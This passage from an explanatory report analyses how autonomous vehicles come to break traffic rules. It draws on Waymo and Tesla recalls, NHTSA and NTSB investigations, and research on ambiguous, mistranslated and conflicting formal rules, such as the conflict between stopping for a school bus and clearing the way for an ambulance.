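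Waymo began installing the update in mid-September (AutoSpies) and finished on 6 November (The Straits Times). The fleet therefore drove for about four months after the crash before the first cars received the update. The recall appears to cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

### Wrong information from a person

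A car can also break a rule because a human misinformed it, as when a Waymo remote assistant gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus. To trace such a failure, an engineer can replace the assistant's answer like any other output. Suppose a car stops for a concrete block, the assistant tells it that the block is an empty bag, and the car drives on. The engineer reruns the event with the answer "concrete block". If the car stays stopped this time, the wrong answer caused it to drive on.

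That doesn't explain why the assistant was wrong. The video may have been blurred, the question may have been badly worded, or the assistant may have had only a few seconds to reply. The engineer should also check what the car's sensors reported. If the lidar had measured a solid object and the design let a single human answer override it, then another wrong answer could cause the same failure even after the assistant is corrected.

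### A breach designed in

In January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars with the test version of Full Self-Driving, a system that steers and brakes while a human driver supervises. Tesla had included a feature that let the cars roll through some stop signs without stopping. According to its recall filing, the feature worked only at intersections where every road had a stop sign, and only if all these conditions held:

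- the car was travelling below 5.6 mph
- it had detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection
- visibility was sufficient
- every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or lower.

Whether this was a breach depends on whether an analyst scores it against the car's specification or against traffic law. A Tesla that crosses at a steady 5 mph obeys its specification, scoring +0.6 against the limit of 5.6 mph. But it violates traffic law, which requires a full stop. If the analyst defines a full stop as 0.1 mph or less, to allow for sensor noise, the car scores −4.9. The diagnosis is that the specification contained a wrong rule.

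Replacement exposes a deliberately designed violation because the car still rolls through the stop sign when the engineer supplies true positions, true paths and perfect braking. The violation also recurs whenever the design's listed conditions hold, whereas a perception fault tends to come and go with light and distance. At that point the investigator should find out who approved the feature instead of continuing to look for a bug.

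The feature's conditions depended on what the car had detected. If the cameras missed a cyclist, the car could skip the stop that would have given it and the supervising driver more time to notice her. One defense of the feature is that human drivers also skip the stop at empty intersections, and Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries the feature had caused. Tesla agreed to disable the feature with a software update after meeting with NHTSA.

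### Tesla's red-light violations

NHTSA opened a broader inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2025, covering 2.88 million cars. *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a Xinhua report reprinted by 新浪汽车, gives the initial count as 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection on a red light and hit another vehicle. NHTSA also planned to examine how the system behaves at railway crossings. By December 2025, it had raised its count to at least 80 violations.

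These are clearly violations, since a red light is rarely ambiguous, but their cause is unclear. Some owners complained that the system failed to recognize traffic signals, and others that it did not stop fully at red ones. The first complaint suggests a perception fault, but a fault in any module could explain the second. Tesla has also built recent versions around one large neural network, so engineers have few intermediate outputs to replace. They can instead alter the input, for example by changing the color of the light in the recorded images, and see whether the car's response changes.

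According to NHTSA, several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla later took action to fix the problem there. A failure that repeats in one place is unusually good evidence, because engineers can return with a test car and change one thing at a time. But if the network misreads a certain arrangement of signals, repairing only that intersection leaves the problem at others with the same arrangement.

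Tesla tells drivers to watch the road and take over when necessary, so a driver who let the car run a red light may also have violated a clear instruction. As in Tempe, a finding against the driver can stand alongside one against the system.

### Where developers have found faults

Companies rarely publish such traces, so researchers have studied open-source driving software instead. For *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (2020), Garcia, Feng and colleagues searched the records of Apollo and Autoware up to July 2019 for changes that fixed a defect. Two of the researchers examined each of the 766 changes separately and then resolved their disagreements. This left 499 bugs, or 454 excluding the duplicates found in Autoware.

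The study labelled each bug by its root cause, its symptom and the component that contained it. Separating causes from symptoms helps with diagnosis because the same symptom can have many causes. A car that fails to stop in an emergency might have a missing condition check, a wrongly set variable or two processes that interfere with each other. Two of the 13 root causes, a missing but necessary "if" and an "if" with incorrect logic, closely match faults in a conditional rule.

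The study is a limited guide to violations on the road. It includes only bugs that developers noticed and fixed, and many of these, such as errors in installing the software or in its manuals, never affected a moving car. Its 13 root causes are programming mistakes. None covers a network that learned the wrong pattern from its training data (the "Data" category refers to errors in how the code stores and converts information) or a feature like Tesla's rolling stop, where the code did what its designers wanted.

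A later study of the same two systems, *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), examined 1,331 bug fixes and grouped them by type of change. Developers often changed path planning, the flow of data between parts of the program, or configuration files. A wrong value in a configuration file can make a car break a rule even when its code is correct, so investigators need to compare the car's settings with the intended ones before searching the code.

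## Ambiguous rules

An investigator can score a recording against only one formula. If a clause has two readings, it yields two formulas, and the same drive can pass one and fail the other. The clause counts as ambiguous only in situations where its reasonable readings require different actions.

Whether a rule is ambiguous can depend on the situation. Under Dutch law, a driver must stop at an amber light unless it is so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. Prakken's *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017) lists this phrase among those that need judgement. Suppose one programmer takes "reasonably" to mean braking at up to 3 m/s² and another allows 5 m/s². At 30 mph, with a half-second delay before braking, their cars need about 37 and 25 metres to stop. If the light changes when the cars are 80 metres away, both stop, and at 15 metres both drive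 on. The rule is ambiguous at 30 metres, where only the second car stops.

The amber rule has a vague threshold. Other faults in wording have the same effect, as these invented rules show.

| Fault | Rule | Situation | What the readings prescribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined term | Do not start to overtake within 50 metres of a crossing. | The car moves out 60 metres before the crossing and would draw level with a van at 45. | Carry on if overtaking starts at the lane line. Drop back if it starts beside the van. |
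| Unclear reference | If a cyclist is waiting behind a bus, stay back until it moves off. | The cyclist rides around the stopped bus. | Go if "it" is the cyclist. Wait if "it" is the bus. |
| Unstated scope | Stop for a school bus with flashing lights. | The bus is on the far side of a divided highway. | Stop if the rule covers both sides. Drive on if it covers only the car's own side. |

Rules with exact numbers can still be ambiguous. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) gives the example of a dialysis machine whose requirements set separate air-detection thresholds for "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so either threshold could apply at exactly 200 mL/min. The overlap check for rule tables would detect this ambiguity, but not one caused by an unclear pronoun.

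### Misreadings that nobody notices

An ambiguous rule is more dangerous when engineers don't notice the ambiguity, because each assumes that everyone else reads the rule the same way and no one asks what the writer meant. Researchers call ambiguity *nocuous* when readers interpret the same text differently. Early work by Francis Chantree and colleagues, among others, dealt with phrases such as "architectural components and connectors", in which "architectural" may describe both nouns or only the first.

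Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2011), in *Analysing Anaphoric Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements*, measured the ambiguity of pronouns such as "it" and "their". These pronouns appeared in about 6% of the 26,829 sentences in 11 requirements documents. The team picked 200 passages where the pronoun could refer to at least two things and asked 38 computing professionals (academics, research students and developers) which one it meant. At least 13 people judged each passage. In one sentence about a system's manual mode, seven took "it" to mean a part of the specification called the MANUAL schema, and six took it to mean the system's behaviour. All 13 judges agreed on another sentence with two candidates.

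The team counted a passage as harmless if the share of judges who chose the most common answer exceeded a threshold, and as nocuous otherwise. With 13 judges and a threshold of 0.9, one dissenter is acceptable (12/13 ≈ 0.92) but two are not (11/13 ≈ 0.85). At thresholds of 0.9 or higher, more than 60% of the passages were nocuous. That figure does not apply to whole documents, because the team chose passages with at least two candidate answers. The judges saw only a sentence or two of context. Engineers on a real project have more context, but it helps only if they all share it.

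Readers can also agree on the action a rule requires even when they disagree about what one of its words refers to. In one passage, seven judges chose "the CCSDS parameters" as the referent and seven chose "these parameters", but both phrases meant the same parameters. An investigator who polls engineers should therefore ask what the car ought to do rather than what a word refers to.

Conditional sentences, the form most safety rules take, can also be ambiguous. Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021), in *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, asked 104 practitioners about 12 conditional clauses and found no single way to interpret them formally. For example, "if the officer waves, proceed" may mean that the car must wait for a wave, or that a wave is one of several reasons to go. If the officer has turned away and the junction is empty, the car must wait under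 the first reading but may be allowed to leave under the second.

### Proving that the ambiguity came first

After a crash, calling the rule unclear is a convenient defence because it shifts blame from the programmer to the rule's wording. Someone with a motive to find ambiguity can find it in almost any sentence, so the investigator needs evidence of ambiguity unaffected by that motive.

Polling engineers who do not know the outcome, as with the delivery robot's 2 metres, establishes that a second reading is reasonable, but not that anyone on the project held it. To establish that, the investigator looks for work that people on the project based on the same clause before the failure. For example, the programmer of the overtaking rule might have let the car draw level with the van at 45 metres, while a tester wrote a script that marks this as a failure. The code and the script would show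 the two readings, and the version history would give the date of each. An old test failure that someone closed as "error in the test" may be the best evidence of such a disagreement.

Design documents can show the same split. If the hazard analysis uses braking at 3 m/s² for an amber light and the planner's design notes use 5 m/s², the two teams read "reasonably" differently. But if the code, tests and documents all follow one reading and the car did something forbidden under it, the ambiguity did not cause the failure. The investigator should also look for questions engineers asked about the rule at the time. A written answer from whoever was responsible for the rule establishes which reading applied, at least for the people who received it.

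Language models can do a first search for ambiguous rules with little effort. In an experiment in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, a program translated each of 64 dialysis requirements into logic five times, and a solver checked whether the translations were equivalent. It flagged 12 requirements as sensitive to interpretation, and none after a round of clarification guided by the solver's results. The clarified text is consistent but not necessarily right, because it may express a reading that the clinicians never intended.

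Five translations by one model are also less independent than readings by five engineers. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) describes a way to vary the readers by giving models different background knowledge, to simulate people with different expertise. For instance, a software engineer may take "real-time" to mean millisecond precision, while a colleague from another field may not. An investigator can use such tools to choose which clauses to ask real engineers about, but not to find out what the project's own engineers believed.

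### An overtaking rule in logic

Anyone who translates a rule into logic has to choose one interpretation of it. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz et al., 2017), by a team of computer scientists and legal researchers, translates the German law on overtaking. One clause requires the driver to move back to the right lane "as soon as possible". A programmer has to make at least three choices before a car can follow this clause.

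To define overtaking, the team marked four instants: when the car touches the lane divider, is fully in the left lane, touches the divider again on the way back, and is fully back in its lane. Their earlier definition had only the first and last of these, so it could not specify when the car starts to return.

*When is it possible to return?* German law sets no fixed gap. From legal commentaries the team took the test that the overtaken vehicle must be able to stop behind the car if the car brakes in an emergency. If both can brake equally hard, the gap in a case like the one they simulated must exceed

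d = v₁t + v₁²/2a − v₂²/2a,

where v₁ is the speed of the overtaken vehicle, v₂ is the speed of the car, t is the reaction time and a is the braking rate. The simulation started with speeds of 11.1 and 16.7 metres per second, and used a reaction time of one second and braking of 8 m/s². At those speeds the gap is 11.1 + 7.7 − 17.4, or about 1.4 metres, which few drivers would accept. A programmer who allows two seconds for the other driver to react gets about 12.5 metres. With a gap of 5 metres, one programmer's car has to return and the other's has to stay out, although both implement the same sentence.

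*How soon is "as soon as possible"?* The team first wrote

always (merging ↔ safe to return),

so that the car starts to return exactly when the gap is safe. The simulated car failed this rule. They then replaced the double arrow with a single one,

always (merging → safe to return),

and the same drive passed. The second version forbids the car to return too early but lets it stay in the left lane for ever, which removes "soon" from the law. The first version seems too strict for any driver. The team defined "merging" as the instant when the car touches the divider, and a gap that is safe at that instant is normally still safe a moment later, when the car is no longer "merging". They point out that signal temporal logic could relax the rule by allowing a certain time to return. Somebody would still have to choose the number of seconds.

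Translating a law into a formula can also erase a distinction. According to the team's own legal analysis, a driver who moves out may cause a following driver to slow down safely, but a driver who moves back must not force anyone to brake. The statute uses "endangered" for the first case and "obstructed" for the second, but the team translated both as keeping a safe distance. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues guard against such losses by first combining statutes and court decisions into a more exact rule in ordinary language, which lawyers can check before anyone writes a formula.

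### Precise formulas that miss the rule

Two members of the German team, Rizaldi and Althoff, had already translated part of the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into formulas for highway driving in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015). The convention requires drivers to adapt their speed to the road, the weather, the posted limit and other vehicles. The speed formula includes only the posted limit, because visibility in particular was hard to define. Another rule allows braking only "for safety reasons" and with the brake lights on, and they formalised only the part about the lights. Each formula has a single reading, but a car could satisfy the speed formula while driving just under the limit in thick fog.

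Rizaldi and Althoff used a summary of the treaty that exempts priority vehicles from every rule except the duty to avoid damage. They applied the exemption only to the rule about keeping right, because an ambulance that ignored the safe-distance rule could cause a collision. That is sensible, but the text does not settle the exemption's scope, and another team could apply it more widely.

Their formula for keeping right also appears to contain a slip. The prose exempts a car that is a priority vehicle or is overtaking. As printed, the formula requires a car to be in the rightmost free lane if

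(not a priority vehicle) ∨ (not overtaking).

An ordinary car always meets the first condition, so it breaks the rule as soon as it touches the lane line to overtake. The formula would match the prose if it used ∧ instead of ∨. The notation removed the ambiguity, but the resulting rule is wrong, so a program that checked recordings against it would report violations by careful drivers.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) notes that no comprehensive set of formal traffic rules existed at the time. Researchers have since formalised more rules, including those for intersections, and have tried using language models to translate rules, according to the references in a survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025).

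Known exceptions to a rule are easier to program than unforeseen ones. Dutch drivers must keep right "as much as possible", except in motorway traffic jams or when a police officer directs otherwise. Prakken shows how a programmer can write this rule as "if no exception applies, keep to the rightmost lane" and then list the exceptions. The method fails for exceptions that nobody has listed, and Dutch law has a very broad one. Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act forbids any behaviour that causes danger or impedes traffic, and Prakken reads it as overriding any detailed rule when following that rule would do either. A car programmed with the list would have to recognise such cases itself.

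### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. According to Fortune (2025), Waymo's cars stopped in place or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and some blocked intersections. The company suspended its service. From the street, it looked as if the cars had no clear rule for a dark signal.

Waymo's cars had a rule for dark traffic signals, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals one Saturday. But a car may also request confirmation before it goes. So many cars did this at once that day that a backlog built up, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

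Suppose, for example, that the staff can answer ten requests a minute and the cars normally send five. If an outage raises the cars' requests to 12 a minute, the queue grows by two a minute. After an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 12 minutes, even if every answer is correct.

On this account, the rule for dark signals was clear, but the confirmation rule was a wrong rule because it depended on the false assumption that a person would answer promptly. Waymo introduced the confirmation step during its early deployment and says that it worked in smaller outages. There may also have been a missing rule for cars that get no answer, but the company does not describe what its cars should do then. A Fortune article that cites Koopman notes that driverless cars generally stop in uncertain situations. A power cut can create such situations for many cars at once, which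 is a bigger problem than a single stopped car.

Ambiguity is still a possible cause, because Waymo does not explain what triggered the cars' requests. The order at a four-way stop is clear when a few cars arrive one at a time, but much less clear when pedestrians keep crossing. One rider told The Drive he thought his car could not determine what to do because of the crowds, though he was only guessing. Rules for giving way can also be incomplete. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) examines a proposed rule for automated cars that right-of-way is "given, not taken". Without a further clause to ensure that some car receives it, traffic comes to a standstill.

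Waymo's remedy suggests that the cars were unsure whether the signals were dark, rather than whose turn it was. The company is giving its cars information about regional outages, which would help only with the first question. To settle the matter, an investigator would need to know why and when the car sent each request, and when the answer came. The figure of 7,000 crossings counts only successes and leaves out how many cars got stuck. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argues that Waymo should disclose much more about the traffic jams.

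With the logs, engineers could replay a stalled car's situation and immediately confirm that the signal is dark. If the car then crosses, the wait for confirmation caused the stop. If it stays stopped or requests confirmation again, they should examine the four-way-stop rule. They should also test what happens with fewer confirmations, because the confirmation step may have been preventing cars that mistake a working signal for a dark one from pulling out in front of traffic with a green light.

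### Precise rules or open standards

Following a precise rule can mean breaking an ambiguous one. For safety, Google once capped its test cars at 25 mph on roads with a 35 mph limit. Prakken recounts that California police stopped one that was doing 24 mph with a long queue behind it. State law forbids driving so slowly as to impede "the normal and reasonable movement of traffic", unless the lower speed is necessary for safe operation. The police considered this a violation, but Google could have replied that safety was the reason for the cap, so the law had at least two readings.

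Precise rules let engineers test a car before release and let other road users predict what it will do. Prakken observes that traffic law is more exact than most law because road users need to predict each other's behavior and have no time to reason from first principles. Open-ended standards can cover situations that a list of rules leaves out. "Do not impede traffic" still applies on a road its drafters never imagined, whereas a fixed cap stays the same whether the street is empty or vehicles are queuing behind the car.

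Prakken suggests that developers do not need to program the full legal meaning of a vague term, only a policy that complies with it. Government and industry could agree on such policies together. The law would keep its open standard as a requirement, and the specification would contain a number, such as the largest permitted difference from the speed of surrounding traffic. This arrangement is better for diagnosis, because if the number turns out to be bad, engineers can classify the failure as a wrong rule and know which line to change. If the specification contained the phrase "do not impede traffic" instead, they would first have to argue about what it meant. However, somebody has to keep reviewing the numbers as fleets and roads change.

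The alternative is to train a car on human driving so that it learns when it is driving too slowly. Prakken notes that training does not guarantee lawful behaviour, so developers have to rely on testing. An investigator also has no clause to interpret. The nearest substitute is asking qualified drivers what they would do in the same situation. If nearly all of them would speed up, the car drove badly. If they disagree, the standard was unclear in that situation, and more training on human driving would reproduce the disagreement.

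## Rules that conflict only in certain situations

Two rules can each have a single clear reading and still require incompatible actions in some situations. Asking several engineers what the rules mean will not expose the conflict, because they will agree on each rule's meaning. The system may follow both rules for years before it encounters a situation where it must break one.

Researchers who study software requirements have an exact definition of such a situation. Van Lamsweerde and colleagues named it a *boundary condition*, in a narrower sense than the edge of a single rule. It is a situation B in which goals that are otherwise compatible cannot all hold. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* (2022) explains the tests that B has to pass. With W for facts about the world and G₁ to Gₙ for the goals, they are:

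- *Inconsistency:* W, B and all the goals together are contradictory.
- *Minimality:* dropping any one of the goals removes the contradiction.
- *Non-triviality:* B is not just the negation of the goals, ¬(G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ), which means "at least one goal fails".

The usual example is a pump in a mine, which *ACoRe* (2023), a paper on resolving such conflicts automatically, also uses. The pump has to remove water before the mine floods, but a running pump could ignite methane. In the notation for rules about time, the goals and the boundary condition are

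G₁ = always (high water → pump on at the next moment)

G₂ = always (methane → pump off at the next moment)

B = eventually (high water ∧ methane).

B passes the inconsistency test because, once the water is high and methane is present, G₁ requires the pump to be on at the next moment and G₂ requires it to be off. It passes the minimality test because the pump could run if G₂ did not exist, and stay off if G₁ did not exist. It passes the non-triviality test because the goals can also fail without B. For example, a bug might keep the pump off when the water is high and the air is clean.

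Minimality keeps unrelated goals out of the diagnosis. Suppose engineers add a third goal, that an alarm sounds whenever there is methane. Dropping the alarm goal leaves the contradiction in place, so B is a boundary condition for the two pump goals but not for all three. Minimality also excludes impossible situations, such as water that is both high and low, because they remain contradictory whichever goal the engineers drop. Non-triviality excludes the true but useless answer that the goals conflict whenever one of them fails.

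Tests that cover high water and methane separately will all pass, so a team can release the controller without noticing the conflict. An overlap check on a rule table would find it, because both rules apply at the same moment. But some conflicts develop over time. Suppose a driverless car must stay still while a school bus has its stop arm out, and must clear the way for an ambulance within ten seconds of its arrival. The car can obey both rules if the bus driver retracts the arm in time. The rules conflict only if the arm stays out for the full ten seconds, and a check that compares rules one moment at a time would miss this.

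### Searching for conflicts

Engineers can test a proposed boundary condition with a solver, a program that checks whether any sequence of events satisfies a set of formulas. *How to Identify Boundary Conditions with Contrasty Metric?* (2021) describes this method for goals written in linear temporal logic, a notation for sequences of separate moments. For the mine pump, engineers run the solver once with both goals and two more times, leaving out a different goal each time. They also check that B differs from the negation of the goals.

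Generating good candidates is harder. *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021) uses local search, in which a program makes small changes to a formula, such as replacing "and" with "or", and keeps the versions that do better. *Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* uses the form and meaning of the goals.

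A search can return many conditions that describe the same conflict. For the mine pump, one could be "at some time the water is high, and either there is methane or the pump stays off". This condition passes all three tests, but the part about the pump staying off is just a failure of G₁. An engineer who always keeps the most general condition would choose this longer one over B.

*Identifying Boundary Conditions with the Syntax and Semantic Information of Goals* reports that the "contrasty" metric removes more redundant conditions, and the metric also handles the example better. The engineer takes the longer condition, excludes every case that B covers, and tests the rest. In those cases the pump stays off at high water with no methane. That contradicts G₁ even without G₂, so the reduced condition fails the minimality test. The longer condition therefore describes no conflict beyond B.

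Engineers next assess how likely and how severe each conflict is, and then choose a countermeasure. In the mine, they could weaken G₁ to

always (high water ∧ no methane → pump on at the next moment).

The mine may now flood while the gas lingers, but the pump will not cause an explosion. Like the check on rule tables, the search covers only written goals. If one team writes the rules for school buses and another those for ambulances, the solver can't find conflicts between them until someone puts both sets into the same analysis.

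### Ranking the rules

Weakening G₁ settles one conflict, but a driverless car has many rules, so engineers may prefer to rank them. In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed a general form for such a ranking, called a rulebook. Each rule scores every possible trajectory by how badly it breaks that rule, with zero for full compliance. Engineers rank the rules but may leave some pairs unranked. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

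Here is an invented case in which a car has stopped for a school bus and an ambulance is waiting behind the car.

| Trajectory | Metres driven past the loading bus | Seconds the ambulance waits |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 20 |
| Drive on | 15 | 0 |

The car stays if the school bus rule ranks higher and drives on if the ambulance rule does. If engineers have not ranked the two rules, the two trajectories cannot be compared, and the car's behaviour may depend on something arbitrary, such as which trajectory the software evaluated first. Fifty rules make 1,225 pairs, so searching for boundary conditions helps by showing which pairs can conflict.

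Alternatively, each rule can have a penalty, and the planner chooses the trajectory with the lowest total. Suppose driving past a loading bus adds 10 points a metre, and holding up an ambulance adds 5 points a second. Driving the 15 metres past the bus would add 150 points, so the car waits until it has held up the ambulance for 30 seconds, then drives past the bus. Tests in which the children finish boarding before then would not reveal this behaviour.

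Under a strict ranking, no length of wait can outweigh the school bus rule. This can be absurd, because the car would not roll forward even half a metre for the ambulance when no child is in sight. Engineers can add an exception for small movements, but the exception will have its own borderline cases. A ranking is still the better choice for rules that keep cars away from children, because a reviewer can read it and object to it. With a set of penalties, the same decision can go unnoticed until a bus takes 31 seconds to load.

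Ranking the rules also helps with diagnosis. In a conflict the system has to break one of the rules, so an analyst can always record a violation, but the engineer learns very little from it. The four diagnostic questions are more useful when asked about the priority between the rules. If nobody ranked the rules, the priority was missing. If the specification supports either ranking, the priority was ambiguous. If the specification ranked them clearly and the software did the opposite, the software violated the priority. If the software followed a clear ranking and still didn't meet the requirement, the ranking was wrong.

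### Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo's December 2025 recall concerns a conflict of this kind, between staying stopped for a loading school bus and clearing the way for priority vehicles. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo includes school buses and public buses among the priority vehicles. When a car computed that it was impeding a priority vehicle, that vehicle could be the loading bus itself or another one.

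The two rules should never conflict over the loading bus itself. A bus with its stop arm out is not trying to leave, so a stationary car cannot be holding it up. The rules conflict only if the car wrongly predicts what the bus will do. An ambulance behind the car can create a real conflict, because the stationary car may be holding it up.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Waymo releases software that changes how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. |
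| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly. |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts. Waymo later identifies this as the first known event with this cause. |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report from Atlanta. |
| October | Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the behaviour. |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to release a fix outside the normal schedule. |
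| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all the affected cars in stages. |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall. |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles. |

Waymo made the repair before declaring it a recall. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had developed a suitable fix and whether it planned to file a recall for it. The Safety Board made its decision eight days later.

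### The priority or the prediction

Prediction and the priority on clearing the way are both causes under the counterfactual test. An engineer looking only for what had changed would blame prediction alone, since the feature for clearing the way was older than the August release. The table shows how the car should behave under each combination. The results for an ordinary stop with the higher priority on clearing the way come from Waymo's filing, and the others are inferences from it.

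| Prediction software | Higher priority | Ordinary school bus stop | Ambulance waiting behind the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Clearing the way | Stays | Drives on |
| New | Clearing the way | May drive on | Drives on |
| Old | Staying stopped | Stays | Stays |
| New | Staying stopped | Stays | Stays |

At an ordinary stop, the car drives on only if it has both the new prediction software and the old priority. Reversing either would have prevented the breach, so both were causes. In the case of the missed pedestrian and the blocked brake command, by contrast, either fault was enough on its own.

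The ambulance column separates the two causes. Even perfect prediction software would report that the car was in the ambulance's way, and the old priority would then send the car past the bus. The priority was therefore defective before August, although the conflict may have been too rare for anyone to notice. The August release changed neither rule, but it made the cars' software report the conflict far more often. An engineer who had judged the conflict unlikely would have needed to reassess it for that release, because its likelihood depended on Waymo's software as well as on traffic.

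The priority is therefore the better candidate for the root cause, and Waymo fixed it. The company said that after an update, its cars no longer put clearing the way above staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. It did not mention reversing the prediction change. The same release also improved the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways, so nobody could tell from a later fall in violations how much the new priority had contributed.

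Engineers should still find out why the prediction software interpreted a loading bus as one waiting to leave, even if the new priority makes that error harmless at school buses with active signals. The priority does not apply to public buses, which have no stop arm, so a car that wrongly computes that it is blocking one may pull away when it should wait.

Neither candidate is a root cause in NASA's organisational sense, and the filing does not explain how the priority and the August release got through Waymo's reviews and tests. The filing describes the priority in the software but not any in the specification, so it is unclear whether Waymo's engineers never ranked the rules, ranked them wrongly, or ranked them correctly and then programmed something else.

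### Violations that the recall does not explain

In its filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to the behaviour, all dated between 25 September and 14 November 2025. Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, in its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

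Even if all 12 citations in the filing came from Austin, the filing left out eight of the district's 20. Waymo may not have finished analysing those eight, or it may have found a different cause for them. Reports from Atlanta also suggest another cause. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases there since May. If the earliest happened in May, it came about three months before the release that Waymo blamed.

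Austin ISD went further and took five of the 19 violations on its list as proof that the software updates were not working, because they came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about the updates. In one of the five, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. But according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, all 19 happened by 14 November, three days before the rollout ended, so some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software. NHTSA has asked Waymo for the software version in each car, which would settle the question.

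The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused. A pause during those hours would have protected most of the children, whatever the cause was.

The violations continued after the rollout. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that Austin ISD had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, five more in roughly six school weeks. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, there would have been about nine more. But even at that rate, chance would produce five or fewer about one time in nine, so these figures are weak evidence that the update helped.

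### A wrong answer on 12 January 2026

The best-documented of the later violations had a different mechanism. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based largely on video. At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights strobing and both stop arms out. The street has two lanes in each direction and no divider. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

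An empty Waymo travelling in the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

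The likely immediate cause of the breach is the assistant's answer. To a bystander, the car would have seemed to behave as in the recall, stopping for a school bus and then driving on too early, but nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that it computed that it was blocking anyone. The new priority could not have prevented the breach, because it ranks staying stopped above clearing the way only at a school bus with active signals. Once the software accepted that no signals were active, the school bus rule no longer applied, so the two rules no longer conflicted.

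If engineers replay the incident with the answer changed to "Yes" and the car still leaves, they should check whether it computed that it was blocking another vehicle.

The wording of the prompt may have contributed to the error. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so a single "No" does not show which one the assistant was answering. "Active signals" could also mean the lights, the stop arms or both. Four vehicles had already driven past the bus, which might have suggested to someone watching the video that the signals were off. These are only possibilities, because the NTSB has not published what the assistant saw or how long the assistant had to answer. It also has not explained why the car sent the prompt. The cameras may have failed to recognise the signals with enough confidence on a clear morning, or Waymo's design may have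 required confirmation at any confidence level.

Whether the rule was wrong or violated depends on whether the analyst counts remote assistance as part of the system. If the system is only the car, it may have obeyed a specification that let it leave once an assistant ruled out active signals, and the rule was wrong because it relied on the assistant always being right. If the system includes remote assistance, it violated the rule by failing to stay stopped for a loading school bus. NHTSA used the broader definition in its December 2025 letter to Waymo. It defined the system under investigation to include related systems "on or off the vehicle" and asked for the criteria by which either the software or an assistant decides that a car may pass a stopped school bus.

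The wider boundary is more useful here because it keeps the prompt, the video link and the assistant's training within the investigation, and each of them is easier to change than the law or the bus. How often the cars rely on such answers also matters. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey in which Waymo and six other developers refused to say how often remote staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the January error was rare or regular.

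### Whether the remedy worked

NHTSA opened its query into the school bus remedy on 6 November 2026. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

Both statements can be true, and neither gives the rate of violations. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete. About 36 school weeks passed between the update and the query. If the later incidents were spread evenly over those weeks, they could outnumber the earlier ones even with a weekly rate almost three-quarters lower.

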